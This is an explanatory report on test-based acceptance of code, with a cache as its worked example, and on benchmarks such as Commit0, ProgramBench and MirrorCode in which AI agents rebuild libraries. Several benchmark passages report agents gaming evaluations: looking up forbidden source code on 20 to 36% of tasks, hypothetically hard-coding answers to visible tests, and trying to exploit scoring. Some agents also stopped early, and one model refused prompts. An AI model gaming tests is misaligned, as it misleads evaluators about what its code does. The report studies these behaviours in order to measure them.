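# Does passing the tests certify the code? Writing a library from a specification as an acceptance test for AI agents

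## What does it mean for a library to meet its specification?

A software library is code that other programs call to do a particular job, such as parsing dates, drawing charts or querying a database. In some benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring AI systems, an AI agent must write a whole library. The agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands over many steps. It receives a description of what the library must do, writes the code, and is scored on the tests the code passes. Companies that buy software from contractors have long worked in much the same way, so most of the terms for discussing a passing result come from software verification, the study of how to show that a program does what it should.

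A specification states what the software must do. It can be prose, formulas, or a running program whose behaviour the new code has to match. An implementation is code meant to satisfy a specification. A test runs the implementation on chosen input and checks the output, and a suite is a collection of tests. An acceptance test is the agreed check, usually a suite, that decides whether delivered software counts as meeting its specification. In the field's standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), the purchaser usually carries out this test after installation, with the vendor taking part, to make sure that the product meets the contractual requirements. The related entry for acceptance testing gives the aim as letting a customer decide whether to accept the system. A customer can sensibly decide on evidence well short of proof. In a benchmark, a grading script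 decides by a fixed rule.

### A cache with room for two keys

The rest of this report uses one very small library, a cache, as its example. A cache keeps copies of data that a program has needed recently, so the program doesn't have to fetch or compute them again. Its space is limited, so it needs a rule for what to discard. This one holds two entries and discards the least recently used. Its two operations are put, which stores a value under a key, and get, which returns the value for a key.

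That description sounds complete, and it still leaves a programmer guessing. Does reading a key count as using it? What happens when the key is absent? A more exact specification treats the cache as a list of at most two key-value pairs, in order from least to most recently used:

- put(k, v) removes any pair that already has key k. If two pairs remain, it removes the one at the front. It then adds (k, v) at the back.
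- get(k) moves the pair with key k to the back and returns its value. If no pair has key k, it signals an error and leaves the list alone.

The implementation need not contain such a list. Programmers usually build these caches from faster structures, and any of them is acceptable if a caller who sees only the results of put and get cannot tell the difference.

### Contracts

An operation's contract is the part of the specification that states what must be true before the call and what the operation guarantees afterwards. Hoare introduced the classic notation for this idea in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* in 1969. P{Q}R means that if the assertion P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and later writers call R the postcondition. Hoare's worked example is a routine that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a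 quotient q and a remainder r. Its postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is less than y. Because this postcondition doesn't refer to particular numbers, it covers every pair of non-negative whole numbers, which no list of worked divisions could do.

The condition "when Q finishes" does not guarantee that Q finishes. If y is zero, the division routine keeps subtracting zero forever. The theorem still holds, because the routine never produces a wrong result, and Hoare describes the postcondition as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A usable specification of the cache therefore has to require that every call returns.

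In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) treats a software specification like a commercial contract. In the paper's example, a client gives a Paris courier a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package is overweight, the courier has no obligations. Similarly, if a caller breaks an operation's precondition, the bug is in the caller, and the operation has no obligation to it. If the precondition held and the postcondition fails, the bug is in the operation. Meyer adds the class invariant, a condition that must hold after an object's creation and after every public operation on it. For the cache, the invariant is that it never holds more than two keys.

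The contract protects the supplier as well as the client, since it also fixes "how little is acceptable". This leads to Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule, that nobody may add requirements beyond those in a fully spelled-out contract. The rule is about what callers must do to get the result, but the same reasoning protects whoever writes the code from a test that requires something the specification never mentioned. Meyer does allow for background rules that apply without being repeated, like general law and common business practice. People can therefore disagree about what a competent programmer should have taken for granted, and they may disagree a good deal when the specification is hundreds of pages of prose.

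A supplier may also do more than the contract requires. In Meyer's account, a replacement for an operation may weaken the precondition or strengthen the postcondition, because the old contract still holds for every caller who relied on it. Many programs can therefore meet the same specification without behaving identically.

### Every sequence, and the sequences somebody ran

A cache has memory. What get(a) should return depends on all the calls before it, so correctness has to be a claim about sequences of calls. Let D be the set of all call sequences that the contracts permit, and for each sequence s in D let S(s) be the set of results that the specification allows. S(s) is a set because a specification may leave some freedom. Then:

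- program P is correct if, **for every s in D**, the result P(s) belongs to S(s);
- program P passes suite T if, **for every s in T**, the test accepts P(s), where T is some finite selection from D.

The two claims cover different sets, and D is enormous even for a toy cache. With only three keys, and one fixed value for each, there are six possible calls. That makes 7,776 sequences of five calls and more than 60 million sequences of ten, and a real cache accepts any number of keys. The international standard on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2022), notes that exhaustive testing is impossible in nearly all non-trivial situations. Programmers still generalize from T to D. In 1969 Hoare wrote that they usually try the program on particular cases, fix what goes wrong, and after a reasonably wide variety of successes believe that it will always work.

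Here is how the leap goes wrong. An obvious test for the cache is to call put a, put b, put c (leaving out the values) and then check that a has gone, so that get a signals an error. A correct cache passes. So does a cache with one step missing, in which get returns the value but forgets to move the pair to the back of the list. That version discards the oldest insertion rather than the least recently used key. As long as nobody reads anything between the puts, the two orders coincide. A single read separates them:

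| Call | Correct version holds (next to go comes first) | Wrong version holds (next to go comes first) |
|---|---|---|
| put a | a | a |
| put b | a, b | a, b |
| get a | b, a | a, b |
| put c | a, c | b, c |

The correct version drops b, and the wrong one drops a, the key that the program had just used. The fault shows only when a fifth call reads a or b. Of the 7,776 five-call sequences over three keys, exactly 12 expose it, and no shorter sequence does. Each of the 12 is the pattern in the table, with the keys in one of six orders, followed by a read of either dropped key. A tester choosing five-call sequences at random would find one about once in 648 tries, but a tester who thought about the phrase "least recently used" for a minute would write one directly.

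A false accept is code that violates the specification but passes the acceptance test. The wrong cache is a false accept under any test suite that never reads a key between puts.

### Where the right answer comes from

A test needs calls to make and a way to judge their results, called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a predicate that determines whether a sequence of inputs and observed responses is acceptable behaviour. The problem in the survey's title is that trustworthy oracles are hard to obtain. For library benchmarks, it helps to separate oracles by their source: a stated value, a reference implementation or a property.

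The simplest way to check a result is to compare it with a stated value. The tester works out that after put(a, 1), put(b, 2) and put(c, 3), the call get(b) must return 2, and writes the 2 into the test. ISO/IEC/IEEE call this value the expected result and allow testers to predict it from the specification "or another source". A reader can't tell from the test file alone whether someone derived the value from the specification or copied it from an existing program's output.

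A reference implementation is an existing program whose behaviour the testers take as correct. With one, nobody needs to work out the expected answers, because a script can feed ten thousand random call sequences to the new cache and the reference and compare what they return. Differential testing means giving two or more implementations the same input and examining any difference in output. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on C compilers at the computer maker Digital, where machines generated the test programs and people looked only at the disagreements. McKeeman treats a disagreement as a possible bug, because two compilers may differ and both be right wherever the C standard leaves them a choice. The testing standard's definition is stricter in effect, because the alternative version supplies the expected results. The new code then fails whenever it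 differs from the reference, so it has to reproduce any faults in the reference to pass.

A property is a condition that every correct result must satisfy, whatever its exact value. One kind relates several runs of the same program. For a routine that computes the exponential function, the results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1 (allowing for rounding), which a tester can check without knowing either value. Barr and colleagues use this as their example of a metamorphic relation. For the cache, "never more than two keys" is a property, and so is "get straight after put returns the value just stored". The wrong cache satisfies both on every possible sequence of calls, but it fails a third property, that a key just read survives the next put. Properties can cover a huge number of inputs with little effort, but each captures only part of the specification, and somebody has to think of the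 right part.

### When the verdict is wrong

Judging whether an oracle is wrong requires a standard to compare it with. Barr and colleagues imagine a "ground truth", an oracle that always gives the right answer, though they acknowledge that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. An oracle is sound if it accepts only what the ground truth accepts, and complete if it accepts everything the ground truth accepts.

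These definitions apply to single runs, whereas a false accept concerns the whole program, and the difference matters for finding its cause. The wrong cache passed the test with three puts because the suite lacked a revealing input. The oracle was sound, since the output on that run was correct. A false accept can also occur when the suite includes a revealing input. If a test runs put a, put b, get a, put c but checks only that the cache holds no more than two keys, the wrong version passes because the oracle is too weak. Adding more inputs would not fix that weakness.

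The opposite error is a false reject, in which code meets the specification but fails a test. Suppose a test calls get on an absent key and requires the exact error text "key a not in cache". The specification above requires an error but doesn't give its wording, so an implementation that reports "no entry for a" meets the specification and still fails. This is an overspecified test, one that demands a detail the specification leaves open. McKeeman met the same problem with compilers. The C standard requires a diagnostic message for certain faulty programs but leaves its form unspecified, so comparing the messages across compilers proves little. Whether a test is overspecified depends on which specification is in force. If the task is to match a running program exactly, including its error messages, the wording is part of the specification and the rejection is fair.

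### The right product

All of this takes the specification as given. Verification checks software against its specification, while validation checks whether it serves the people who wanted it. Barry Boehm distinguished the two in 1984 with a pair of questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Usage is not always consistent. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary makes the same distinction in its notes, and warns that a system can meet its stated requirements and still not suit its actual users, but it also defines a "validation test" as a test against the specified requirements.

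The cache can fail validation even if its code has no bugs. A user's program might read three items in rotation, a, b, c, a, b, c, and add each one to the cache whenever it is missing. If the cache has room for two items and discards the least recently used, it throws out each item just before the program needs it again, so every read misses. The code does what the specification requires, but many other rules would serve this user better. Tests drawn from the specification cannot reveal this, however thorough they are, because the mistake is in the specification.

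### Tests the agent can see

How much a passing result shows also depends on whether the agent could see the tests while writing the code. With visible tests, the agent can see the results, and sometimes the source, as it works. Held-out tests are used only for grading, and the agent never sees or runs them. *Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built from 54 Python libraries, including the caching library cachetools. Its tests are visible because the agent may run the same unit tests that are later used to grade it.

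If the test with three puts is visible, an agent whose first draft drops the wrong key sees the failure at once and can revise its code until the test passes. This may well lead it to a proper rule for discarding keys. But an agent that can read the test's source could also write code that has no such rule and signals an error for key a whenever the preceding calls were put a, put b and put c. A held-out test of the same behaviour with keys x, y and z would catch this.

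## How do benchmarks turn library writing into an acceptance test?

A benchmark designer who wants an agent to write a library has to decide what to provide, what the agent may consult while working, and which final check determines success. These choices are quite different in Commit0, released in December 2024, than in two 2026 benchmarks, ProgramBench (May) and MirrorCode (June). In all three, the designers start with working software, remove its source code, and ask an agent to write it again. They therefore don't have to invent a specification from nothing, and they know that at least one program can pass their tests.

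### Commit0 hands over the tests

To make a task, Zhao and colleagues take a published Python library, delete the bodies of its public functions, and remove its private helper functions. The public functions keep their names and arguments. The agent receives this stripped code, the library's documentation as a PDF, and the library's own test files. If the library were the two-key cache, the agent would fill in the empty functions put and get.

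The agent can run the tests any number of times. It can also run tools that flag suspicious code or show which lines a test reached, and it can search the web, except for the library's own repository. When the agent finishes, the benchmark copies its code into a clean repository and runs the same tests again. The score is the share of tests that pass, and the benchmark sets no minimum score for acceptance.

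A lot therefore depends on how good the tests are, and Zhao and colleagues chose libraries partly on that basis. Each library has to be more than 95% Python, and its documentation needs both a user guide and a reference that gives the inputs and outputs of functions. The tests have to finish within 30 minutes on one processor and run more than 90% of the library's code. That excludes libraries with whole features that no test touches, but a test can run a line without checking what the line did. The 90% also applies only to the original library. The agent's version may well have branches that the original lacked, and the selection rule doesn't require the tests to reach any of them.

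The first scores are out of date because the models behind them are two years old. Zhao and colleagues built a simple agent that drafts the code and then revises it against error messages. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this agent passed 17.80% of tests on the 16 smaller libraries with its first drafts and 29.30% after seeing which tests failed. OpenHands, then a leading software agent, passed 42.95% on the same libraries and 15.25% across all 54, and no agent reproduced a whole library.

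The counts for single libraries have stayed more useful, because they show how much an average depends on how it is calculated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 179 of 215 tests on the caching library cachetools but none of the 5,663 on babel, which has more than half of the tests in the group of 16. The agent's score is 26% if every library counts equally, 11% if every test counts equally, and zero if only complete libraries count. The paper's introduction also gives 26%, although its results table has 29.30%.

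### ProgramBench lends out the original and hides the tests

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks, each a whole program, ranging from small utilities to the video tool FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. A Commit0 test calls a function by name, so the function has to exist under that name. A ProgramBench test instead runs a command, as a user would, and checks the results, such as the printed text, the files or the exit code (a number that indicates success or failure), so the agent can organise the code however it likes, in any programming language.

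The agent gets the usage documentation and a compiled copy of the original program as its specification, with permission to run the program but not read it. It has no internet access and must finish within 1,000 steps and six hours. When Yang and colleagues ran the benchmark with internet access, a panel of judging models flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20 to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code.

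Suppose the cache came as such a program. The agent could type put a, put b, get a, put c and then get b, and it would learn that reading a key protects it. An agent that never tries this sequence may build a cache that discards the oldest insertion, and every check it does run could still match the original. Commit0 gives the agent both the test calls and the oracle, while ProgramBench gives it the oracle but not the test calls.

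Another agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could read the source code, made that choice. It wrote tests, measured which lines they reached, and wrote more for the lines they missed. The pipeline then discarded any test that the original program did not pass every time, and any test that a dummy program passed. That left between 224 and 14,645 tests per program, with a median of 770. Across 100 of the programs, the tests reach 79.7% of lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. Coverage is much lower for some large programs. The generated tests reach 47% of FFmpeg's lines, so a rewrite could get the behaviour behind the other 53% wrong and still pass.

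A task counts as resolved only if the agent's program passes every test. Yang and colleagues also publish the share of tests passed, but only to compare models, because a single failure can reveal a fundamental flaw and the share doesn't reliably track how much of a program works. None of the nine models resolved a task at release. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

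The number of solved tasks stayed at zero for about a week. GPT-5.5 then solved cmatrix, a program that fills a terminal with falling green letters, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with Yang. *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) lists the best public score on each of the 200 tasks as of late August. Two programs, cmatrix and hex, had reached 100%, and about a quarter of the tasks had reached 95% or more. The list takes the best score for each task from any model, so no single model did this well.

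It isn't always clear which model produced a score, either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. A fallback means the model refused a prompt or the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered in its place. In Luan's runs, Opus stood in for Fable 5 on six of 24 tasks.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* keeps the original benchmark's premise but changes how tasks are made. Its 50 tasks are a separate set, so it does not correct scores on the original 200. Vetto audited the released tasks and designed the new process to address the problems it found, including duplicate tests and ways for an agent to get credit without doing the work. Five models, in up to 15 separate runs, write the tests for each program. A later stage removes duplicate tests, other agents look for leaks and try to exploit the scoring,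 and people make the final decisions.

More independent test writers should cover behaviour that a single writer would overlook, which makes a full pass harder to get. Removing duplicate tests doesn't change whether a program passes them all, because a program that passes a test also passes its copy, but it does affect the share of tests passed. If one feature has forty near-identical tests and another has one, the first counts forty times as much towards that share.

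### MirrorCode shows part of the suite

*MirrorCode*, which the research group Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organisation METR, sits between the other two. The agent again has documentation, a program it can run but not read, and no internet access. This time it also gets example tests and a tool that scores its code against them whenever it likes. Epoch AI holds out an average of 34% of the tests across the 25 programs to catch any agent that just writes a lookup table of expected outputs.

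To solve a task, the agent's program must print exactly what the original program prints on every test, including error messages. This is fair because the agent can run the original and see the wording. Scoring takes place in an environment without the original, so an agent can't succeed by submitting a wrapper that calls it. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

The held-out tests are good evidence that the code is not a lookup table. They are weaker evidence that it handles untested kinds of input, because they come from the same pool as the visible tests: the original's test suites, real-world data, and cases written with a language model's help. If no test in that pool reads a key between two puts, the wrong cache passes both the visible and the held-out tests.

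The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports solve rates at launch of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the models handled the smallest programs, but none solved a large one. These rates aren't comparable with the current leaderboard, for which Epoch AI dropped the small programs, cut the programming languages to two per program, and allowed each attempt seven days and 10 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Most attempts at launch had 1 billion tokens. Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

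Opus 4.7 scored 0% on ProgramBench and 56% on MirrorCode, which came out a month later and also requires every test to pass. The benchmarks use different programs, so the scores are not directly comparable. Spending probably explains part of the gap, since ProgramBench runs with this model cost an average of $3.81 per task and a single large MirrorCode run cost $2,600. But ProgramBench agents rarely hit a limit, and in 98.1% of runs they submitted their work voluntarily. An agent that sees no failing tests has little evidence that its work is unfinished. Luan describes, for example, an agent that reproduced 36% of the measured behaviour of the mapping tool gdal and stopped because it judged the work done.

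### One failure in 2,001 tests

The best-known MirrorCode result is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a niche command for changing date annotations, so the task remains unsolved under MirrorCode's own rule. Epoch AI writes in the main text that Opus 4.7 "solved it", but in a footnote that the best versions "do not strictly solve the task".

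The strict rule follows from what correctness means. A correct library works on every permitted input, so one genuine failure shows that it is incorrect, however many tests it passes. The share of tests passed can badly mislead readers about how serious a failure is. On a suite of all 7,776 five-call sequences over three keys, the least-recently-used cache that ignores reads fails only 12 and scores 99.85%, even though it doesn't track use. The failure in gotree looks far less serious, but the two scores are only a tenth of a percentage point apart, so only a person who reads the failed test can tell.

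All-or-nothing scoring makes a benchmark harder to pass as its test suite grows. If a program had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently, it would pass a suite of 224 tests about 80% of the time, a suite of 770 about 46% of the time, and a suite of 14,645 practically never. These figures exaggerate the effect, because real failures cluster and one missing feature can fail dozens of tests at once. Still, a designer can push scores towards zero just by adding tests. A commenter on the forum post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects to the threshold on these grounds and would rather see the full distribution of test results. Under this rule, a single faulty test, such as an overspecified one, could also fail a correct program.

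An all-pass score can also hide progress. Factory, the company behind Luan's study, sells a coding agent called Droid and ran it on 24 hard ProgramBench tasks in two ways. In one, a single agent wrote the program and decided when to stop. In the other, a separate agent running the same model wrote checks before the coding began and tested each version against them. With Fable 5, the median share of hidden tests passed was 56.7% with the single agent and 89.3% with the separate checker. The rebuilt audio tool sox passed 1,190 of 1,196. No program passed every test, so an all-pass score would be zero in both conditions, which makes it the wrong measure for this comparison. The size of the gain is uncertain because Luan ran each condition once per task and the second used far more computation (14 times as much by cost on gdal).

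The share of tests passed also needs explaining, because it depends on the metric. Luan gives one rebuilt program, the database DuckDB, 80.0% under the benchmark's official metric and 55.6% as a "raw" score. For a decision about one delivered program, the all-pass verdict with a description of any failures is more useful than either percentage. The share is better for comparing agents on the same test suite under the same version of the metric.

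A program that passes every test may still fail on untested inputs. Yang and colleagues call their evaluation a "lower bound" on correctness, meaning that failing proves a program incorrect but passing doesn't prove it correct. As a description of scores, the term is backwards, because if every correct program passes and some incorrect ones do too, the pass rate is an upper bound on the share of programs that are correct. Each benchmark design requires a different inference from the test results to the quality of the software, and the model may also remember the original source code from its training.

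| | Commit0 | ProgramBench and ProgramBench Vetted | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent gets | A library with empty functions, its documentation and its tests | A program it can run but not read, and usage documentation | A program it can run but not read, documentation and example tests |
| What it may run | All the grading tests | The original program | The original program and about two thirds of the grading tests |
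| What it never sees | The original source code | The original source code and all the grading tests | The original source code and about a third of the grading tests |
| What counts as a pass | No fixed line; the score is the share of tests passed | Every test passes | Every test passes, with output identical to the original's |
| What the reader has to infer | Code that the agent revised against these tests also follows the documentation where they don't reach | A program that matches the original on the chosen commands matches it on the others | A program that passes tests it never saw also behaves correctly on kinds of input missing from the whole pool |

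## How are acceptance tests derived from a specification?

Whereas those benchmarks build their tests from existing software, testers who have only a specification start by listing everything the software must do. For each requirement, they divide the possible inputs into classes that the software should treat alike and pick a few inputs from each class, including some at its edges. They then combine the classes, drop impossible combinations, work out the correct result for each remaining one, and note which clause of the specification each test checks.

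### Categories and choices

Testers had been dividing inputs into classes for years, mostly by intuition. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) turned this practice into a procedure with a tool to support it. Its example is find, a command that prints the lines of a file that contain a given pattern. The tester reads the specification and marks each phrase describing a characteristic that affects the result, such as the length of the pattern or how often it occurs in the file. Each characteristic is a category, which the tester splits into choices. For the pattern's length, the choices are empty, one character, several characters, and longer than any line in the file. A test frame combines choices from different categories, and it becomes a test once someone fills in an actual pattern and file.

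The choices include boundary values. For a sorting program, Ostrand and Balcer suggest lists of size 0, of size 1, of 2 to 100 items, and of more than 100. Making 0 and 1 separate choices guarantees a test of each. Sizes 2 to 100 are grouped on the assumption that any size in that range is an equally good test. The categories come entirely from the specification, but testers can also draw on experience and the code when selecting choices. For example, a tester who knows that the program reserves memory in blocks of 256 might add sizes just below, at and just above 256.

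The find command has seven categories, whose choices give 1,944 combinations. Many are impossible, such as an empty pattern that contains several blanks. Constraints rule these out and leave 678. If the file doesn't exist, the command should report the same error whatever the pattern is, so one test is enough. Marking four choices in this way leaves 125 combinations. Marking three more as unusual or redundant, with one test each, leaves 40. The constraints remove only impossible tests, but the later cuts are safe only if certain choices don't interact. Ostrand and Balcer describe the last cut as a judgement the tester makes with limited time and staff.

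For each remaining frame, the tester writes down the commands that set up the file, the command to test, and the expected output. Since the tester has to predict that output from the specification, they usually notice gaps in the specification by this stage. In find, for example, it may be unclear whether a quotation mark at the start of a pattern opens a quoted pattern or is a character to search for. Ostrand and Balcer consider asking the specification's writer about such gaps a form of testing, and they recommend that testers break the specification down independently of the software's designers.

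They also report on the method's industrial use on a version-management system of about 35,000 statements. One engineer wrote test specifications for its 91 high-level procedures in about three weeks, which led to 1,022 tests. The tests exposed 39 faults in the software, though several of the tests were themselves faulty. A separate testing group then found 19 more faults in the implementation, so the derived tests had caught about two thirds of the 58 found in total.

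### Seven tests for put

The same method works on the two-key cache. Put and get are separate units, and each has three categories:

- how many keys the cache holds before the call (none, one or two);
- whether it already holds the key in the call (yes or no);
- whether the key used longest ago is also the key written longest ago (yes or no).

The last category comes from the phrase "least recently used". Together the categories give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations for each operation, or 24 in all. An empty cache can't already hold the key, and the order of use can differ from the order of writing only when there are two keys. These constraints leave seven combinations for each operation, or 14 in all. Get signals an error for any absent key, so the tester can use one test for the four combinations in which its key is absent, which leaves 11 tests.

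The table lists the seven tests for `put`. The wrong version is the earlier cache in which `get` does not move the key to the back. Each list starts with the key that the cache will evict next.

| Set-up | Call under test | Correct version then holds | Wrong version then holds | Clause of put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | put a | a | a | add the new pair |
| put a | put b | a, b | a, b | add the new pair |
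| put a | put a | a | a | replace the old pair |
| put a, put b | put c | b, c | b, c | discard the front pair |
| put a, put b | put a | b, a | b, a | replace the old pair |
| put a, put b, get a | put b | a, b | a, b | replace the old pair |
| **put a, put b, get a** | **put c** | **a, c** | **b, c** | **discard the front pair** |

Only the last of the seven tests exposes the wrong version, when the tester reads back a or b. That is still far better than random five-call sequences, of which one in 648 would expose it. But finding the fault depends on the category for order of use. Without it, put has five tests, and the wrong cache passes them all if the tester uses the simplest set-up for each. The cuts carry a similar risk. If the tester decides that a difference between the two orders needs only one test, the method lets the tester fill in the rest of that test freely, and using put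 b rather than put c will miss the fault.

The table also shows why testers should trace tests to single guarantees and not just to operations. The fault is in get, but a test of put finds it. When the key is present, get has to return the value and move the pair to the back. The wrong version always returns the right value, so it passes a natural test of get, which checks only the value. A list that marks get as tested would not show the missing guarantee, whereas a list with a separate line for "moves the pair to the back" would show that it is untested. To test it, the tester has to call get on the older key, then call put and see which key disappears. The key has to be the older one because reading the newer one changes nothing in either version. The class "the cache already holds the key" was therefore too broad, and a careful tester would split it into one class for the older key and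 one for the newer.

Keeping the links between requirements and tests up to date takes substantial work on a large system. *Automatic Test Generation* (Nebut, Fleurey and colleagues, 2006) attaches contracts to descriptions of how people use a system and generates tests from the result, partly to connect the high-level requirements with the tests that eventually run.

### Deriving the classes from formulas

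The weak point of all this is that a person has to notice the right categories. If the specification is in a mathematical notation such as VDM or Z, which describe a system's state and give each operation a precondition and a postcondition, a program can do some of the noticing. Dick and Faivre (1993), in *Automating the generation and sequencing of test cases from model-based specifications*, developed a method for VDM. A survey by Hierons, Bogdanov and colleagues (2009), *Using Formal Specifications to Support Testing*, sets out its four steps:

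1. Collect the operation's precondition and postcondition and any invariants.
2. Replace every defined term with its definition.
3. Rewrite the result as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made up of conditions joined by "and" (logicians call this disjunctive normal form).
4. Simplify each alternative.

Each alternative that survives is a class of inputs to test. Put has three classes: the key is already in the cache, the key is new and the cache has room, or the key is new and the cache is full. Get has two, for a key that is present or absent. With one test per class, the wrong cache can pass all five, because put a, put b, put c is a valid example of adding a new key to a full cache. The formula for put removes the front pair from the list but has no separate condition for how that pair got there, so the rewriting does not split this case further.

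Methods that account for the cache's memory are better at finding the fault. Dick and Faivre also extract a finite automaton from the specification. This is a map of the system's states and the calls that lead from one to another. A tester could treat "a, then b" and "b, then a" as different states. The call `get a` should then lead from one to the other, and a tester who checks the state afterwards will find the fault. Hierons and colleagues point out that testing software with memory requires finding calls that reach the required state and checking the state after the test.

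Carrington and Stocks, whose work the survey also covers, suggest altering the specification and looking for a test for which the original and altered versions require different results. If "moves the pair to the back" is deleted from the contract of get, the specification describes exactly the wrong cache. The shortest tests that distinguish the two versions are the 12 five-call sequences counted earlier.

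Stocks and Carrington (1996) later organised the classes using "test templates" in *A framework for specification-based testing*. Mathur (2006), in *Foundations of Software Testing*, defines a template as an abstract specification of a class of test cases. The tester starts with all the valid inputs to an operation and repeatedly divides them using standard strategies. One strategy has a ready-made split for each mathematical operator. Where a specification joins two sets, for instance, it requires tests in which one set is empty, one contains the other, they overlap, or they have nothing in common. The result is a tree with the operation at the top and the narrowest classes at the bottom, so every test can be traced back to its operation. MacColl, Carrington and Stocks also use the framework to supply the oracles in *An Experiment in Specification-based Testing*.

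Few libraries come with a specification in Z. A team that wants to use these methods on ordinary documentation has to write the formal version first, and a mistake in that translation will end up in the tests.

### Tests written before the code

A team can also write tests before the code exists and treat them as part of the specification. In test-driven development, which the programmer Kent Beck popularised, developers write new code only after an automated test fails for lack of it. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) describes a cycle in which the developer writes a test for one tiny feature, adds the code that makes it pass, and then improves the code's structure without changing its behaviour. Advocates recommend about five minutes per cycle and ten at most. A developer building the cache might start with "put a, get a" and reach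 "put a, put b, get a, put c" some cycles later. But the developer has to think of that later test, because test-driven development sets a rhythm for writing tests and doesn't include a procedure for deriving them.

Acceptance-test-driven development applies the same idea to the agreement with the customer. Its classic tool is Fit, which Ward Cunningham created in the early 2000s. The customer writes examples in a table, with inputs in some columns and expected results in others. A programmer writes short connecting code, called a fixture, that passes each row to the software, and Fit colours the results green or red. A customer who can't program could still write a row in which the key b should be gone after put a, put b, get a and put c. The customer and the programmer can then argue about that row before anyone has built anything. The table is an executable part of the specification, but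 it gives expected results only for the sequences it lists. The written rule about discarding the least recently used key still has to cover the rest.

### Does writing tests first produce better code?

Studies of this question resemble benchmarks because they usually measure "external quality" as the share of the researchers' own tests that a programmer's code passes. A 2013 meta-analysis by Rafique and Misic, *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, combined 27 studies and found a small improvement in quality and little or no effect on productivity. The quality gain was larger in industrial studies than in academic ones and grew with task size.

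More recent experiments are less favourable to test-driven development. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) reports 12 experiments with 411 participants at eight universities and four companies. The participants, all new to the method, built small programs such as a bowling scorekeeper and never saw the tests used for grading. The control group also worked in short cycles but wrote the tests after the code in each one. Participants using test-driven development scored 7 percentage points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.5 points lower to 0.3 higher, which is compatible with no difference. Results of individual experiments ranged from 29 points lower to 17 higher.

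The choice of control may explain much of the conflict. Most earlier studies compared test-driven development with a waterfall process, in which testing waits until the whole system is written, so any benefit could have come from the short cycles and not from the order of work. Data from Fucci and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They recorded 82 programming sessions by 39 professionals at two companies and measured how long and how regular the cycles were, and how often the test came first. Quality fell as cycles became more irregular (a correlation of −0.36) and longer (about −0.25), but its correlation with writing tests first was only 0.12 and not statistically significant. The study was observational, so the better programmers may have worked in steadier steps. However, *Comparing the Results of Replications in Software Engineering*, a 2020 paper, describes three replications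 at the security company F-Secure in which test-driven development beat the test-last method every time, though the size of the advantage depended heavily on the site.

For novices on small tasks, then, writing tests first probably has a small effect, and whether it helps or hurts isn't settled. Writing tests first is certainly no substitute for a separate acceptance test.

### Two suites, two verdicts

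The choice of acceptance test matters more than the choice of development method. In *Test cases as a measurement instrument in experimentation*, Dieste, Uyaguari and colleagues (2021) graded the same 74 programs with two test suites per task. The writers of the ad hoc suites used their best judgement to turn the requirements into tests. The other suites came from equivalence partitioning, which divides inputs into classes much as Ostrand and Balcer do. Every suite ran at least 96.5% of the statements in a correct program, so by that measure they were about equally thorough. However, the ad hoc suites gave scores 33 percentage points higher on average, and only three programs got nearly the same score from both suites.

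Dieste and colleagues attribute the gap to how the suites were written. Ad hoc writers tended to test an important requirement several times, so groups of tests passed or failed together. Partitioning put much more weight on invalid inputs, which programmers often overlook. Which of the two programming tasks appeared to go better depended on the suite. With the partitioned suites, the estimated effect of test-driven development kept its direction but shrank by at least half, from 16 points lower to 6 points lower at one company and from 14 points higher to 7 points higher at the other. Santos and colleagues' suites for these tasks have the same number of tests as the ad hoc suites and are probably the same suites, so their 7-point difference might also be smaller under a partitioned suite.

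Partitioning may produce overspecified tests, such as one that demands a particular response to invalid input when the requirements don't mention invalid input. Dieste and colleagues don't recommend either method, but they suggest trying a suite on programs that meet a known share of the requirements before relying on its scores. They also found that of the 13 published experiments on test-driven development that measured quality with test suites, none reported how the researchers had derived the tests.

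### What benchmark suites leave out

Benchmark papers say where their tests come from, but the tests are rarely derived from the specification. Commit0 uses each project's own tests, which maintainers typically accumulate as regression tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. A suite that was derived from a specification can also become a regression suite. After their trial, Ostrand and Balcer's team saved a transcript of the last complete run to compare with future releases, and from then on the expected result was whatever the program had done before. ProgramBench's tests work this way from the start, because the original program had to pass every one of them.

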